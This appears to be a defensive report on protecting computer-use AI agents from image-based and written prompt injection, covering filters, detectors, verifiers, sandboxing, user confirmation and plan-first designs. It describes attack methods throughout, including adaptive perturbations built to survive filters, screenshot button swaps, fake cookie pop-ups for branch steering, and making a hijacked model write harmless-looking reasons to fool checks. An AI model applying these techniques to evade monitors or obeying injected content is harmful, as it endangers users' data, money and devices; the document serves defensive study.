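The clean-task figure for WebMirage without a filter is 100% because Han and colleagues kept only tasks the agent could already do. The Chameleon figures come from an imitation of RedNote, a Chinese social media site.

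The strongest noise halved WebMirage's success rate, but it made the agent fail 41.5% of its clean tasks. Much of the apparent protection may come from the agent no longer recognizing the products. The blur did not measurably harm clean tasks, but it stopped only about one attack in ten.

These figures probably understate how much filtering damages small text, because Han and colleagues filtered only the product images and left titles and prices sharp. An agent's owner who has only a screenshot would have to locate the images first or filter the whole screen.

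Noise of 8 was much more effective against Chameleon than against WebMirage, even though Chameleon's perturbation could be twice as large. The length of the target text may explain the difference. Chameleon's target is a web address, which one wrong token ruins, and WebMirage's targets are much shorter.

Zhang and colleagues object that noise of 8 visibly spoils photographs, which matters to a site's human visitors. The agent's owner could avoid this by adding noise only to the agent's copy of the screenshot. But without a clean-task score, we can't tell how well the agent would still work.

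Han and colleagues also tried a defence that changes the labels on the page instead of the pictures. At every step, they replaced the labels that WebMirage's images target with random six-character codes, so the attacker couldn't prepare for them. On retail tasks, attack success fell from 93.8% to 11.7%, but clean-task performance fell from 100% to 15.9%. With LLaVA-1.5, the attack still succeeded slightly more often (11.8%) than the agent completed clean tasks (10.8%). The models apparently couldn't handle the codes. Training might fix this, but Han and colleagues don't know whether the defence would still work afterwards.

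### Attackers can prepare for a filter

An attacker who knows which filter an agent uses can include it in the search for a perturbation:

minimise the average of −log P(y | p, t(s + δ)) over many filters t

Here, s + δ is the altered screenshot, p is the text the model receives, and y is the attacker's target text. At each step, the program applies a randomly chosen blur, crop or noise pattern before it measures the loss. The search therefore favours changes that still work after any of these, such as raising the values of neighbouring pixels together. The attack may then need a larger perturbation or more computation.

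Aichberger and colleagues already do this for one alteration, the shrinking of the screenshot, which they include in their search. The original shrinking function may not let an attacker calculate a gradient, so they replace it with a similar function that does. An attacker could replace JPEG's rounding in the same way. Gu and colleagues' image for chatting agents also survived compression when they had prepared it to do so.

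WebMirage's search doesn't include the filters in the table, so an adaptive attack that included them could well do better than those figures. Choosing a filter at random for each screenshot makes the attack harder, but the attacker can still prepare for the whole range of filters.

### When a filter helps the attacker

Filters can also make written attacks more effective. In *DIBench*, Hu, Mo and colleagues (2026) tested phone agents that had to choose among products, hotels or restaurants, for example by finding the cheapest. The researchers put misleading text on one option and counted the attack as a success when the agent chose that option but hadn't chosen it on the matching clean screen.

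One study tested three screenshot filters (mild noise, JPEG compression and resizing), each at two strengths, on four agent frameworks with two models and two kinds of text. In about a third of the 96 combinations, the attack succeeded more often with the filter than without it. In the worst case, noise raised the attack's success rate from 45.8% to 60.0%. Nearly all the increases occurred with Qwen2.5-VL, the older of the two models, and some increases are small enough to be due to chance.

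Hu and colleagues suggest that filters can obscure the information the agent needs to choose well. If the agent can't read the prices clearly, it may rely more on whatever stands out, including the attacker's text.

### How SnapGuard judges a screenshot

A detector leaves the screenshot intact and decides whether the agent should see it. *SnapGuard* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents one that runs on an ordinary processor and doesn't need a vision-language model. It combines a measure of how smooth the picture is with a search for suspicious phrases.

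For the first part, the program converts the screenshot to greyscale and calculates how steeply the brightness changes at each pixel. The score is the variance of these values:

score = average of (steepness²) − (average steepness)²

Suppose the steepness is 200 at edges and 0 everywhere else. If edges make up 20% of a busy page, the score is 8,000 − 1,600 = 6,400. If edges make up 5% of a plain page, the score is 2,000 − 100 = 1,900. SnapGuard treats scores below 4,450 as suspicious because Du and colleagues found that malicious screens tended to be smoother than ordinary ones.

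The second part uses optical character recognition (OCR), which turns pictures of text into text. To reveal faint writing, SnapGuard first copies the screenshot and inverts every pixel brighter than 240 in the copy. On a white page, pale grey letters with a brightness of 235 stay the same while the background changes from 255 to 0, so the letters become easy to read. A program then searches the text from the original screenshot and the copy for invitations to click, requests for passwords, links, and attempts to override the user's instructions.

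This trick doesn't work on the faintest text. Black letters at 2% opacity, like those in the phone study by Zhang, Xie and colleagues, have a brightness of about 250 on a white page. SnapGuard inverts both the letters and the page, to 5 and 0, so the contrast stays just as low. For black letters on white, the trick only helps when their opacity is at least about 6%, and people may already notice them at 5%.

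Du and colleagues tested SnapGuard on 948 clean and 2,185 malicious images from eight kinds of attack. It detected 66% of the malicious images on average. It raised false alarms on 4% of clean standalone pictures and 14% of clean screenshots. SnapGuard took 1.81 seconds per image, nearly all of it for OCR.

The table compares its detection rates for six of the attacks with those of two other detectors. One prompts GPT-4o to report whether the image contains an attack. The other, PromptArmor, uses a language model to check the text extracted from the image.

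| Attack | SnapGuard | GPT-4o | PromptArmor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions shown to computer-use agents | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Instructions in forum and GitHub posts | 71% | 92% | 38% |
| Misleading pop-ups | 70% | 84% | 0% |
| Perturbation across a whole page | 53% | 0% | 0% |
| Altered product photo on its own | 75% | 4% | 0% |
| Altered product photo in a screenshot | 13% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-4o was better at finding readable attacks and raised no false alarms, but it took 14.5 seconds per image and missed nearly all the perturbations.

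It isn't clear what SnapGuard detected to get its 53% for whole-page perturbations. A perturbation adds fine grain, which shouldn't make a page smoother. SnapGuard may have responded to a plain page design instead, in which case it would also flag a harmless login page. A tester could check this by comparing each altered page with its clean copy.

The last row matters most to the company with the office-supplies agent. SnapGuard raised an alarm for 13% of screenshots with an altered product photo and 14% of clean ones, so an alarm doesn't help the company detect this attack.

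Another way to detect a perturbation is to check whether small changes to the image disrupt it. A program called JailGuard makes several slightly altered copies of an input and raises an alarm if the model's answers to them differ too much. In Du and colleagues' tests, JailGuard detected only 8% of attacks and raised false alarms on 28% of clean images. It can't detect an attack that survives all the alterations, because the model then gives the attacker's answer every time.

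### A day of false alarms

Suppose an agent takes 200 screenshots in a day and one of them is malicious. With SnapGuard's rates of 14% for false alarms on screenshots and 66% for detection, the owner can expect:

- 199 × 0.14 ≈ 28 false alarms
- 1 × 0.66 = 0.66 correct alarms

The detector catches two-thirds of attacks, but only about 2% of its alarms are correct because clean screenshots vastly outnumber malicious ones. If only one screenshot in 10,000 is malicious, which may still be a higher rate than most users encounter, the detector raises about 2,100 false alarms for each correct one.

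False alarms are a serious problem if each one stops the agent. At a false-alarm rate of 14% per screenshot, a task with ten screenshots would finish without a false alarm only 0.86¹⁰ ≈ 22% of the time if the alarms were independent. In practice they would cluster, since an agent that spends an hour in a plain-looking program might trigger an alarm at every step. Asking the user to approve each suspicious screenshot isn't much better, because someone who has dismissed 28 false alarms will probably dismiss a real one too.

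With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the same 200 screenshots would produce only 0.2 false alarms a day, and about 77% of alarms would be correct. An owner should therefore measure the false-alarm rate on the agent's everyday screens before turning a detector on. The delay of 1.81 seconds per screenshot also adds up to about six minutes a day.

### Showing the detector the agent's plan

A detector might do better if it could see how the agent reacted to the screenshot. Hu and colleagues tested this with the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-32B, comparing a detector that received only the screenshot with one that also received the user's task and the agent's plan. The ranges in the table cover four agent frameworks, each with two models.

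| Misleading text | Detected from the image alone | Detected with the plan |
|---|---|---|
| A plain instruction | 18.2% | 0.0% to 9.3% |
| An instruction set off by special characters | 21.2% | 0.0% to 5.3% |
| A claim that the task is already finished | 79.3% | 8.0% to 20.0% |
| An order to ignore earlier instructions | 97.0% | 53.3% to 69.3% |
| All of these combined | 99.7% | 60.0% to 77.3% |

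Neither version raised a false alarm on the clean screens, which is better than SnapGuard's result. But even if the test had included all 1,000 clean cases in the benchmark, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.3%.

The detector missed most of the plain instructions, which look more like ordinary product text. An attacker who knew about the detector would avoid the more obvious wording.

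Hu and colleagues suggest that the plan made detection worse by adding irrelevant or conflicting information. But the lower figures don't prove that access to the plan is harmful, because the researchers asked the two versions different questions. They asked the version without the plan whether the image contained an attack, and the version with it whether an attack had influenced the plan. If the agent ignored the misleading text, "no" was a correct answer to the second question, yet it still counted as a missed attack. A fairer test would ask both versions the same question, or count only the cases in which the agent chose the attacker's option.

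### Training the model to resist

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model while training it. For each example, a program searches for the perturbation that does the most damage, then adjusts the model's weights so that it gives the correct answer anyway:

minimise over the weights: the average of (the highest loss any allowed δ can cause)

The loss here measures how unlikely the model is to give the correct answer. Random noise, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' experiment, isn't a good substitute for searching for δ.

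This takes a lot of computation for a computer-use agent. If the program takes ten attack steps for each training step, training needs roughly 11 times as many gradient calculations. Even then the practice attacks would be weak, since Aichberger and colleagues needed up to 28,000 steps for a patch that worked on many screens. They also note that researchers keep finding weaknesses in models that had seemed robust.

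Developers can use less compute by retraining only the image encoder, the part of a vision-language model that turns a picture into numbers for the language model. Robust CLIP retrains CLIP, a widely used encoder, to keep its output for an altered picture close to the original encoder's output for the unaltered one. Developers can then swap in the retrained encoder without retraining the language model.

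Such an encoder is reliable only for changes about as large as those it was trained on, so one that resists changes of up to 4 may not resist the changes of 16 or 32 used against agents. Training it to ignore small differences might also make it miss faint but important ones, such as the grey of a disabled button. Han and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues didn't include adversarially trained models among the defences they tested, so their results don't show how well this training would work against WebMirage or Chameleon.

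Developers can also train a model to ignore instructions that don't come from the user. *DIBench* gives some indirect evidence of how well this works. In a simulated app, the combined text steered an agent in 49.8% of trials when it ran on Qwen3-VL, 8.7% when it ran on Gemini 3 Flash and 3.8% when it ran on GPT-5.2. Hu and colleagues think the closed models may have stronger defences, but the training methods for these models aren't public.

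GPT-5.2 was less resistant to subtler text. Claiming that the task was already finished succeeded in 23.4% of trials when used on its own. Combining that claim with the other instructions worked far less often, probably because the more obvious parts made the model more likely to resist.

Owners who can't retrain a model can add a warning to its prompt. In Hu and colleagues' tests, a sentence about possible injections lowered attack success in 15 of 16 combinations, in one case from 44.6% to 5.3%. But in another combination, the agent's share of correct choices fell from 44.0% to 32.0%. Zhang and colleagues' warning had almost no effect on the Chameleon attack, lowering its success rate on LLaVA-1.5 from 60.75% to 60.21%. Chameleon's image contains no instruction that the model could recognize and ignore, so training a model to resist written instructions may not help much either.

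### Matching the defence to the attack

A text detector is useful only if the attack contains text. Han and colleagues tested WebSentinel, which looks for injections in a page's text, and WebMirage still succeeded in 86.5% of trials. They also tested a consistency check in which a separate model describes each picture and a program compares the descriptions with the agent's interpretation. The attack succeeded in 90.5% of trials against this check, probably because it can change which product the agent chooses without changing how the agent interprets the picture.

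| Defence | Attack it addresses | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Blur, compression, cropping or noise | Perturbations | Perturbations prepared for the filter, and readable text |
| Text detector | Readable instructions | Perturbations, and text that looks like ordinary content |
| SnapGuard | Readable or moderately faint text, and some perturbations | Altered photos on busy pages |
| Adversarial training or a robust encoder | Perturbations | Larger changes than those used in training, and readable text |
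| Training or a warning against injected instructions | Readable instructions | Perturbations, and subtler text |

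## Checking actions and limiting what the agent may do

If an altered image gets past every filter and detector, the program that carries out the model's actions may still be able to stop the attack. It can check each action before carrying it out, or refuse some kinds of action altogether.

### A verifier that never receives the screen

Aichberger and colleagues suggest adding a verifier, a separate check that compares each proposed action with the user's request before the program carries it out. It would receive the request and the proposed actions but no screenshot, so a wallpaper's pixels couldn't affect it directly. They describe the idea in one sentence and didn't test it, but three examples show where it would probably work.

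Suppose a user asks the agent to tidy the inbox, and the wallpaper makes the model write a command that opens a terminal and fills the disk. Tidying an inbox doesn't require a terminal, so the verifier should reject the command. The attack that opens a website is a little harder to catch because many people read their email in a browser. If the verifier receives the five actions one at a time, opening the browser and clicking the address bar look normal, and only the typed address reveals the attack.

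Suppose a seller's altered photo makes the office-supplies agent choose the wrong chair. The proposed action, "click 7", doesn't identify the product to the verifier. Adding the product's name wouldn't help much, since the user asked for a chair and the wrong product is also a chair. Verifying the order at checkout could work better if the order list includes a product number or a maximum price. If the list only includes "a comfortable office chair", the verifier has almost nothing to compare the purchase with.

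The third example is a harmful command in a task that needs the terminal anyway, as in the experiments by Liu, Sun and colleagues. The verifier has to judge the command itself. Copying a private login key has nothing to do with installing tmux, so a good verifier would probably stop it. But many genuine installers add lines to a configuration file, and stopping a VPN service can be a normal step in fixing a network problem. Without the page, the verifier can't determine whether such a step came from the installation guide or from an altered image.

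An attacker who knows about the verifier can also try to influence it through the action, for example by making the hijacked model add a code comment claiming that the user has already approved the command. The comment makes the target text longer, which makes the image harder to prepare. The owner can make the attack harder still by removing comments and explanations before the action reaches the verifier.

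### More context, more exposure

A verifier that receives the screenshot can identify item 7, but the altered image can then affect the verifier too. If the verifier runs on the same model as the agent, a patch that controls the agent may also disrupt the check. A model from a different family is safer because image patches rarely transfer between families, but it offers less protection against readable instructions, which often work on several models.

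Aichberger and colleagues also suggest that the agent itself compare its next actions with the request and the current state of the task. The agent would have plenty of context for this check, but the check would depend on the model that the image may already control.

When a developer uses Anthropic's computer use tool, separate classifiers scan the screenshots for possible prompt injections. If they find one, they steer Claude to check whether the instruction came from the user. According to Anthropic's 2025 guide, the classifiers previously made Claude ask the user for confirmation. The newer approach interrupts people less, but it leaves the decision to the model that has just read the suspicious text. Anthropic tells developers to keep their other precautions even with the classifiers on.

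A compromise is to give the verifier selected facts as text, such as the web address, the product's title and price, or the recipient of an email. The program should take these from the browser or the shop's order page, because a hijacked model could misreport them. An altered photo can't change the price in the basket, though a seller can still write a misleading title.

### Three checks against image attacks

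Zhang and colleagues came closest to testing Aichberger and colleagues' proposal. They had DeepSeek-V3, a language model that doesn't process images, compare each action with the user's instruction and stop the agent if the action looked inconsistent or risky. On their imitation of NetEase Cloud Music, this lowered the success rate of the Chameleon attack on OS-Atlas from 43.75% to 36.42%, so it stopped only about one in six of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. It also blocked some harmless actions, although the researchers don't say how many, and every step required a second model call.

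This result is surprisingly poor, since the attack made the agent open an address the user had never mentioned. The verifier may have struggled to tell a promotional address from an ordinary link on a music site because it couldn't see the page. DeepSeek-V3 is also an old model, and a newer one might do better. But a rule allowing only the music site's own addresses would have stopped every visit to an outside promotional page, without needing a model.

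WebMirage is a harder case because the attacker's product is on the same site as everything else. Han and colleagues tested the attack against WebGuard, which estimates how risky an action is before the agent carries it out. With WebGuard, the agents completed all their clean tasks, but the attack succeeded in 91.9% of trials, the same rate as without it. Clicking on a product is a low-risk action, and a risk check that blocked it would make shopping impossible.

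The consistency check barely affected the attack, and it lowered performance on clean tasks to 92.5%. Using it would have made more clean tasks fail than attacks.

### Checking the target and the reason separately

Clicks are hard to verify because "click (450, 320)" means nothing without the screen. *Visual Confused Deputy* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) therefore separately checks a small picture of what is under the pointer and the reason the agent gives for clicking.

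In computer security, a confused deputy is a program tricked into misusing its authority. Liu, He and colleagues apply the term to an agent that clicks something other than what its model selected. They name three possible causes: the model misjudges a button's position, someone alters the screenshot on its way to the model, or the screen changes between the screenshot and the click.

The researchers demonstrated the second cause on a dashboard for security staff. Malicious software in the agent swapped the pictures of two buttons in the screenshot, so that "Acknowledge Alert" appeared where the real screen had a button for resetting administrator credentials. The swap took eight lines of code and no adversarial perturbation. The demonstration didn't include a language model. Instead, the researchers clicked where a model would have clicked and confirmed that the reset dialog opened.

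Their check works in four steps:

1. A program cuts out the part of the screenshot around the click.
2. A small model turns this picture into a list of 384 numbers. It does the same with the agent's stated reason.
3. The program compares each list with stored examples of permitted and restricted buttons or reasons. It uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in exactly the same direction and lower when they differ.
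4. If the closest match for either the picture or the reason is a restricted example, the program blocks the click.

For example, if a button's similarity is 0.80 to the closest restricted example and 0.65 to the closest permitted one, the program blocks it. The whole check takes about 14 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics card, far less time than the agent's model takes to choose an action.

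The two checks catch different mistakes. Liu, He and colleagues simulated one correct click and three wrong ones on each of 260 screenshots from professional programs. The picture check alone blocked 83.1% of the wrong clicks, and adding the check on the stated reason raised this to 87.4%. In another test, harmful and harmless actions used identical grey buttons such as "Send". The picture check caught none of the ten harmful actions, and the reason check caught all ten. With only ten cases, however, the reason check's true miss rate could still be as high as 26%.

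Even the best version blocked 11.2% of correct clicks in the test with professional programs. If false blocks were independent, a task with 20 clicks would finish without one only about 9% of the time:

0.888²⁰ ≈ 0.09

The check also depends on examples from the programs the agent will use. When the researchers used examples from a different collection of attacks, the check blocked every harmless instruction. More examples don't necessarily help. In one version, increasing the text examples from 20 to 40 reduced the share of safe actions the check allowed from 50% to 17%.

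The check has a more basic limitation against the attacks in Aichberger and colleagues' study, because it examines clicks and those attacks do harm mostly through typed text. The researchers acknowledge that it can't judge a terminal command or the body of an email, or notice when several harmless clicks are harmful together. It would probably also miss WebMirage, because the attacker's product looks like any other product and the agent has an ordinary reason to click on it.

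The reason check also depends on a hijacked agent revealing its intentions. To simulate a hijack, the researchers replaced the reasons in 50 cases with openly dangerous ones. The check caught all 50, and wrongly blocked 4 of 50 genuine reasons. But an attacker who controls the model's text could make the model write a harmless reason next to a harmful action. The picture check is more useful here if the program captures the picture from the real display. If the program used the altered screenshot, the check would find "Acknowledge Alert" and allow the click.

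### Giving the agent its own computer

None of these verifiers is reliable enough to be the only protection. The owner should also limit what the agent can do, using rules that the model can't change. An instruction in the prompt to avoid a site is not such a rule, because a hijacked model can ignore it. OpenAI advises developers to enforce these limits in the code that carries out the actions.

OpenAI's demonstration is an extreme example. The model operates a text editor, but the program accepts only three inputs: a fixed note, the command to select all text and the command to save. If an attacker hijacked the model, the program would reject any other input. A useful agent needs more freedom, but its owner can still allow only the actions a task requires.

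Anthropic recommends running the agent in a dedicated virtual machine or container with as few privileges as possible. A container separates a program from the rest of the computer but shares the core of the computer's operating system, so a virtual machine usually offers stronger separation. The container in OpenAI's guide runs under an ordinary user account and can't connect to websites or other machines. When the container stops, the software deletes the files inside it.

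Isolation doesn't help if the owner gives the agent access to everything outside. OpenAI tells developers not to connect personal files, credentials or the Docker socket to the container. A program could use the socket to control other containers and often the whole host computer. OpenAI also recommends starting browsers with no environment variables, because the browser would otherwise inherit any passwords or access keys they contain.

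Aichberger and colleagues go further and recommend that people avoid these agents for now or use them only in tightly controlled environments, such as virtual machines without sensitive data. Few people who want help with their email or shopping can follow this advice completely.

People who use finished products may not get isolation at all. *Inside Claude Cowork*, an analysis of Anthropic's desktop agent by the security company Pluto Security, reports that the agent normally works on files in a virtual machine, but its computer use runs on the real desktop. A user who has read about the virtual machine could easily assume that the agent's clicks are also confined to it. A separate user account without administrator rights is a weaker alternative that can keep the agent away from the user's other files if their permissions are set correctly, but the agent can still use anything in its own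 account.

### Passwords, sites and commands

An agent can't reveal a password it has never received, so Anthropic advises against giving the model login details. For tasks that require an account, Anthropic explains how to put a username and password in the prompt, but warns that working in applications with a login increases the risk from prompt injection.

The user can avoid this by logging in before handing the browser to the agent. The model never receives the password, but a hijacked agent can still do whatever the logged-in account allows. The company with the office-supplies agent could also give it a separate shop account with a low spending limit and a fixed delivery address. The agent might still buy the wrong chair, but it couldn't spend thousands or send the order to a stranger.

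An allowlist limits the agent to a set of approved sites. Anthropic recommends one, and OpenAI advises developers to allow network connections only to the sites a task requires. An allowlist works well for an agent that uses one shop, but poorly for one that researches unfamiliar topics. It also can't remove harmful content from approved sites. A seller's photo still reaches the office-supplies agent, and if the shop has a messaging function, a hijacked agent could use it to send out private data.

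The simplest way to limit the commands an agent can run is to leave out programs it doesn't need. An agent that only sorts email, for example, can do without a tool for running commands. Liu, Sun and colleagues' attacks all required a terminal, so they would have failed on a computer without one if the agent had no other way to run commands. Developers can easily overlook this limit because Anthropic's introductory example gives Claude a tool for running commands alongside the computer use tool.

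OpenAI also recommends limiting the number of steps and the running time. These limits can interrupt a long chain of actions, but an attacker can fit both programs from Aichberger and colleagues into a single answer. A limit on disk space would be more useful against the command that keeps writing to a file.

### Asking the user

An agent may need to take actions that can cause harm, such as sending emails, making purchases or deleting files, so the owner can't simply forbid them. Anthropic recommends asking a person to confirm decisions with real consequences, and OpenAI's computer use guide advises keeping a person involved in high-impact actions.

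A model may write several actions in one answer, and together they can complete a whole multistep task before the model's next turn. Anthropic therefore warns developers to ask the user for confirmation before each consequential action. If a program asked only once per answer and showed only the first action, a user might approve "open browser" and unknowingly approve a visit to the attacker's site. Developers can also set Claude to return one action at a time, but the agent then works more slowly.

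One of OpenAI's examples shows the user the complete script and runs it only if they type "yes". A programmer would spot a harmful command this way, but many users couldn't tell what the script does. Asking users to approve "click (756, 491)" would help almost no one.

People also get used to approving requests. Suppose an agent performs ten tasks a day with 40 actions each. If it asks before every action, the user has to answer 400 questions a day, nearly all about something harmless. Asking only before each purchase might reduce that to ten, which would give the user a much better chance of reading each question properly.

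In Liao and colleagues' tests of OpenAI's Operator, attacks succeeded about four times as often when every request was approved as when everything the safeguards flagged was stopped. If users stopped half of the flagged attacks, the success rate would be roughly 19%. The researchers didn't observe real users, so their results don't show how often people approve requests carelessly.

A good confirmation question tells the user what the action will do in terms they can check, such as the product, price and delivery address. The program should read these details directly from the order page. If the agent's model writes the question, an attacker can make the model describe an expensive chair as the one on the list.

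### Keeping a record

Logs can reveal an attack that left no obvious trace, though they don't prevent it. In Liu, Sun and colleagues' tmux example, a list of the agent's commands would have included the one that copied the file.

The log should contain the screenshots, the model's answers, the actions the program carried out and any approvals. Liu, He and colleagues point out that this log can still mislead if someone alters the screenshot before it reaches the model. In their example, the saved screenshot shows "Acknowledge Alert" where the click landed, so the log looks normal. To detect the alteration, the owner also needs a screenshot that separate software takes directly from the display.

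The agent shouldn't be able to change its own log, or a hijacked agent could delete the evidence. The log also needs protection because its screenshots may contain private emails and account details. Deleting old screenshots after a few weeks reduces the risk of exposing this information, but may destroy the only record of an attack discovered later.

### The wallpaper attack, step by step

Suppose a user installs a wallpaper altered to target an agent's model, then asks the agent to tidy a webmail inbox. The agent first opens the attacker's website, which contains further instructions to run a command, look for passwords and forward private emails. Researchers have demonstrated the first step only in the model's text output, and the later steps are a plausible continuation.

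| Step | Limit that can stop it | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|
| The wallpaper appears in a screenshot | A virtual machine with a plain background | Direct help with programs and files on the user's own desktop |
| The model writes the attacker's actions | None, but a verifier may reject them before they run | Some speed, and some harmless actions |
| The browser opens the attacker's site | An allowlist containing only the webmail site | Following links in emails, such as parcel tracking |
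| The agent runs a command | No terminal or command tool | Help with installing software or processing many files |
| The agent finds saved passwords or personal files | No stored credentials and no shared folders | Automatic login and easy access to attachments |
| The agent forwards private emails | Confirmation before every message it sends | Unattended replies |
| The agent deletes emails | Permission to archive but not delete | Automatic clearing of the mailbox |

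The plain background is the easiest limit to apply, and it prevents this attack even if the agent works on the user's real desktop. But it doesn't protect against an altered picture inside an email. The allowlist and the lack of a terminal are more useful there because they work wherever the image appears.

The limits also serve as backups for one another. If the attacker gets around the allowlist by posting instructions on a permitted site, the agent still has no terminal or saved passwords. If the user carelessly approves a message, the log shows where it went.

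The agent must still be able to read the inbox to tidy it, so a hijacked agent could forward a password reset code through the webmail site, which is on the allowlist. Of the limits in the table, only the confirmation request could stop this, so it should show the recipient's full address and the complete message. A user who wants the agent to work overnight without questions could instead let it sort and archive emails but never send them.

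## Planning before the agent looks at the screen

Most of the checks and limits described so far take effect after a model has looked at the screen and chosen an action. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that instead hides the screen from the model that chooses the actions. This model writes the complete plan before the agent takes its first screenshot, so an altered image cannot add anything to the plan.

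### A planner that never reads untrusted content

The design adapts the dual large language model (dual-LLM) pattern, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023 for text-based assistants. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes the pattern as pairing a privileged model, which plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted data directly, with a quarantined model, which reads the data but can only return values.

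Suppose a user asks an assistant to find the date of a meeting in a document and email it to Bob. The privileged model writes a short program that gets the date and sends it. The quarantined model reads the document and returns the date. If someone has hidden an instruction in the document to forward all the user's emails, the privileged model never reads it, and the quarantined model has no tool for sending email.

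The document could still contain a false date. CaMeL, a 2025 system that builds on Willison's pattern, therefore labels every value. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the labels record where a value came from and who may read it, and CaMeL checks them before it calls a tool.

Planning before the agent looks at the screen seems unworkable for computer use, because the planner has no information about whether the browser is open, where a button is or whether a pop-up has appeared. CaMeL's checks also need commands whose meaning is clear without the screen. The meaning of a click depends on what is on the screen, so Foerster and colleagues left these checks out of their version.

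### One plan for many possible screens

In single-shot planning, the planner can't predict which screen will appear, but it can often list the likely ones and write down what to do in each case. This produces a program with many branches, which an interpreter, a piece of ordinary software, runs. When the program needs information about the screen, the interpreter calls a perception model. This vision-language model can describe the screen or return the position of a button, but it can't change the program.

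Foerster and colleagues tell the planner to organize its program around three operations:

- **Observe:** the perception model describes the current screen.
- **Verify:** a quarantined model compares the description with an expected condition, such as "a cookie banner is visible", and answers OK, FAIL or UNKNOWN.
- **Act:** the program clicks or types, depending on the answer.

The planner's standing instructions also include routines for common situations, such as a closed browser or a click that had no effect. The plans average 213 lines of code, 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines, 5 calls and 4 branches for CaMeL's plans on a benchmark for text-based assistants. About half the steps are fallbacks that aren't used in a given run.

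### Downloading an invoice

Suppose a user has logged in to their electricity supplier's website and asks the agent to download the October invoice. A simplified plan could look like this:

1. Describe the screen. If a browser is open, continue. If the desktop is showing, find the browser icon and click it. Otherwise, stop.
2. Type the supplier's web address, which the user gave in the request.
3. If a cookie banner is visible, find its "Accept" button and click it.
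4. If a login page is visible, stop and ask the user to log in.
5. Find the link to the invoices and click it. If there is none, open the account menu and look again.
6. Find the download button for October and click it.
7. If the download hasn't finished, try once more, then report a failure.

Suppose the desktop has a malicious wallpaper, designed to make a model write a command that opens the attacker's website. An ordinary agent might carry out this command, but here the interpreter treats whatever the perception model writes in step 1 as a description of the screen. The command probably matches neither of the expected descriptions, so the plan stops and the agent doesn't open the attacker's site, though the user doesn't get the invoice.

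An attacker who knows the design would prepare a different image. It could make the perception model falsely detect an open browser, or return the position of another icon so that the agent opens the wrong program. The attacker still can't add a step, but they can falsify the answers that the existing steps depend on. Once the browser covers the wallpaper, they need another image on the web page itself.

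### Branch steering

Foerster and colleagues call this kind of attack branch steering. The attacker misleads the agent about what is on the screen so that it follows a branch of its own plan that suits the attacker.

The cookie banner in step 3 is an easy target because nearly every browsing plan includes a step for handling one. In one of the researchers' attacks, an advertisement imitates a cookie pop-up. The plan requires the position of the "Accept" button, the perception model returns a position inside the advertisement, and the agent's click opens the attacker's site.

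If an advertising network rejects a direct link to a malicious page, the attacker can link to a harmless site with looser rules and put another fake pop-up there. Under the plan, the agent looks for cookie pop-ups on each new page without checking whether it is on the right page.

The other attack uses altered pixels. The user wants to browse the natural products database on drugs.com, and the page has a manipulated banner at the top. The researchers calculated the banner's pixels using the weights of UI-TARS-1.5-7B, their perception model. When the model processes the page, it returns the position of a link to a drug called Rhapsido, along with the explanation that the drug is a natural product. The agent clicks on a genuine link elsewhere on the page rather than on the banner, much as altered product photos can change which item an agent selects.

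Foerster and colleagues tried two more checks. In one, a separate model compares each proposed click with the document object model (DOM), the browser's internal outline of the page. In the other, a model from a different company also examines the screenshot and the perception model's answer.

The DOM check flagged 6 of 10 runs with a fake pop-up in a simple image advertisement and raised false alarms on 4 of 17 harmless tasks. Some advertisements can contain their own web code, which lets the attacker rewrite the text that the DOM check relies on. The screenshot check flagged 5 of 10 runs with these advertisements and raised false alarms on 3 of 17 harmless tasks. The pixel attack got past both checks, even at a setting that allowed many false alarms, but the researchers demonstrated this on only one page.

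More promisingly, the cookie attack failed by itself in some runs because the plan searched only for elements of the type "button", which an image advertisement can't contain. Narrowing searches in this way would therefore be a simple improvement, though it wouldn't stop advertisements with their own code.

### What the design guarantees

The design guarantees control-flow integrity, which means the agent can carry out only the operations in the plan, in the order and under the conditions that the planner set. This holds however effective the attacker's image is, provided the attacker can't tamper with the planner, the user's request or the interpreter.

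Planning before looking at the screen doesn't guarantee that the perception model's answers are true. An attacker may still influence which branch of the plan the agent follows, where it clicks and what text it copies from the screen. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm*, point out that a misled perception model can send a planned click to the wrong target without changing the program. For example, if step 6 of the plan is to click the download button and the perception model mistakes a button that closes the user's account for it, the interpreter will click the wrong button while still following the plan.

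Foerster and colleagues rank attackers' goals by what each would require:

| Attacker's goal | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|
| Make the task fail | One false answer |
| Send the agent to the attacker's site | One false answer about a predictable element, such as a cookie pop-up |
| Make the agent click on a chosen element | An altered image that gets past any additional checks |
| Transfer money or submit a form | A plan that already includes this, a logged-in account and at least two consistent false answers |
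| Steal data | A plan that reads something and then sends it, with false answers at both steps |
| Add an action that isn't in the plan | Impossible by design |

The fourth row may be too optimistic. On a site with one-click purchases, a single false position could make the agent buy something, even if the plan was only to open a product page.

Restoring CaMeL's labels wouldn't completely solve the problem either. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) finds that labels that follow data but not control flow are insufficient for some plans with branches. Suppose the user names two suppliers and asks the agent to pay whichever invoice is overdue. Both names come from the user, so both carry a trusted label, but a false statement on the screen can still affect which supplier gets paid. CaMeL has a stricter mode meant to cover such cases.

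### How many tasks the agent still completes

The researchers first ran three ordinary agents on OSWorld's 369 computer tasks, giving each agent one attempt per task and at most 15 steps. They then gave the tasks that each agent had completed to a version with a separate planner. The table shows how many of these tasks the new version completed.

| Model that views the screen | Tasks | Completed on the first attempt | Completed in at least one of five attempts |
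|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 60 | 41.7% | 65.0% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 76 | 28.9% | 63.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 109 | 28.4% | 56.9% |

The last figure is the source of the claim that the design retains up to 57% of the performance of frontier models. But it compares five attempts by the isolated agent with one by the ordinary agent, and depends on someone being able to tell which attempt worked. That may be acceptable for changing a font, but not for sending an email or buying a chair. With a single attempt, the isolated agent retained 28.4%. This may understate its relative performance, because the ordinary agent had just completed all of these tasks and might not complete every one again.

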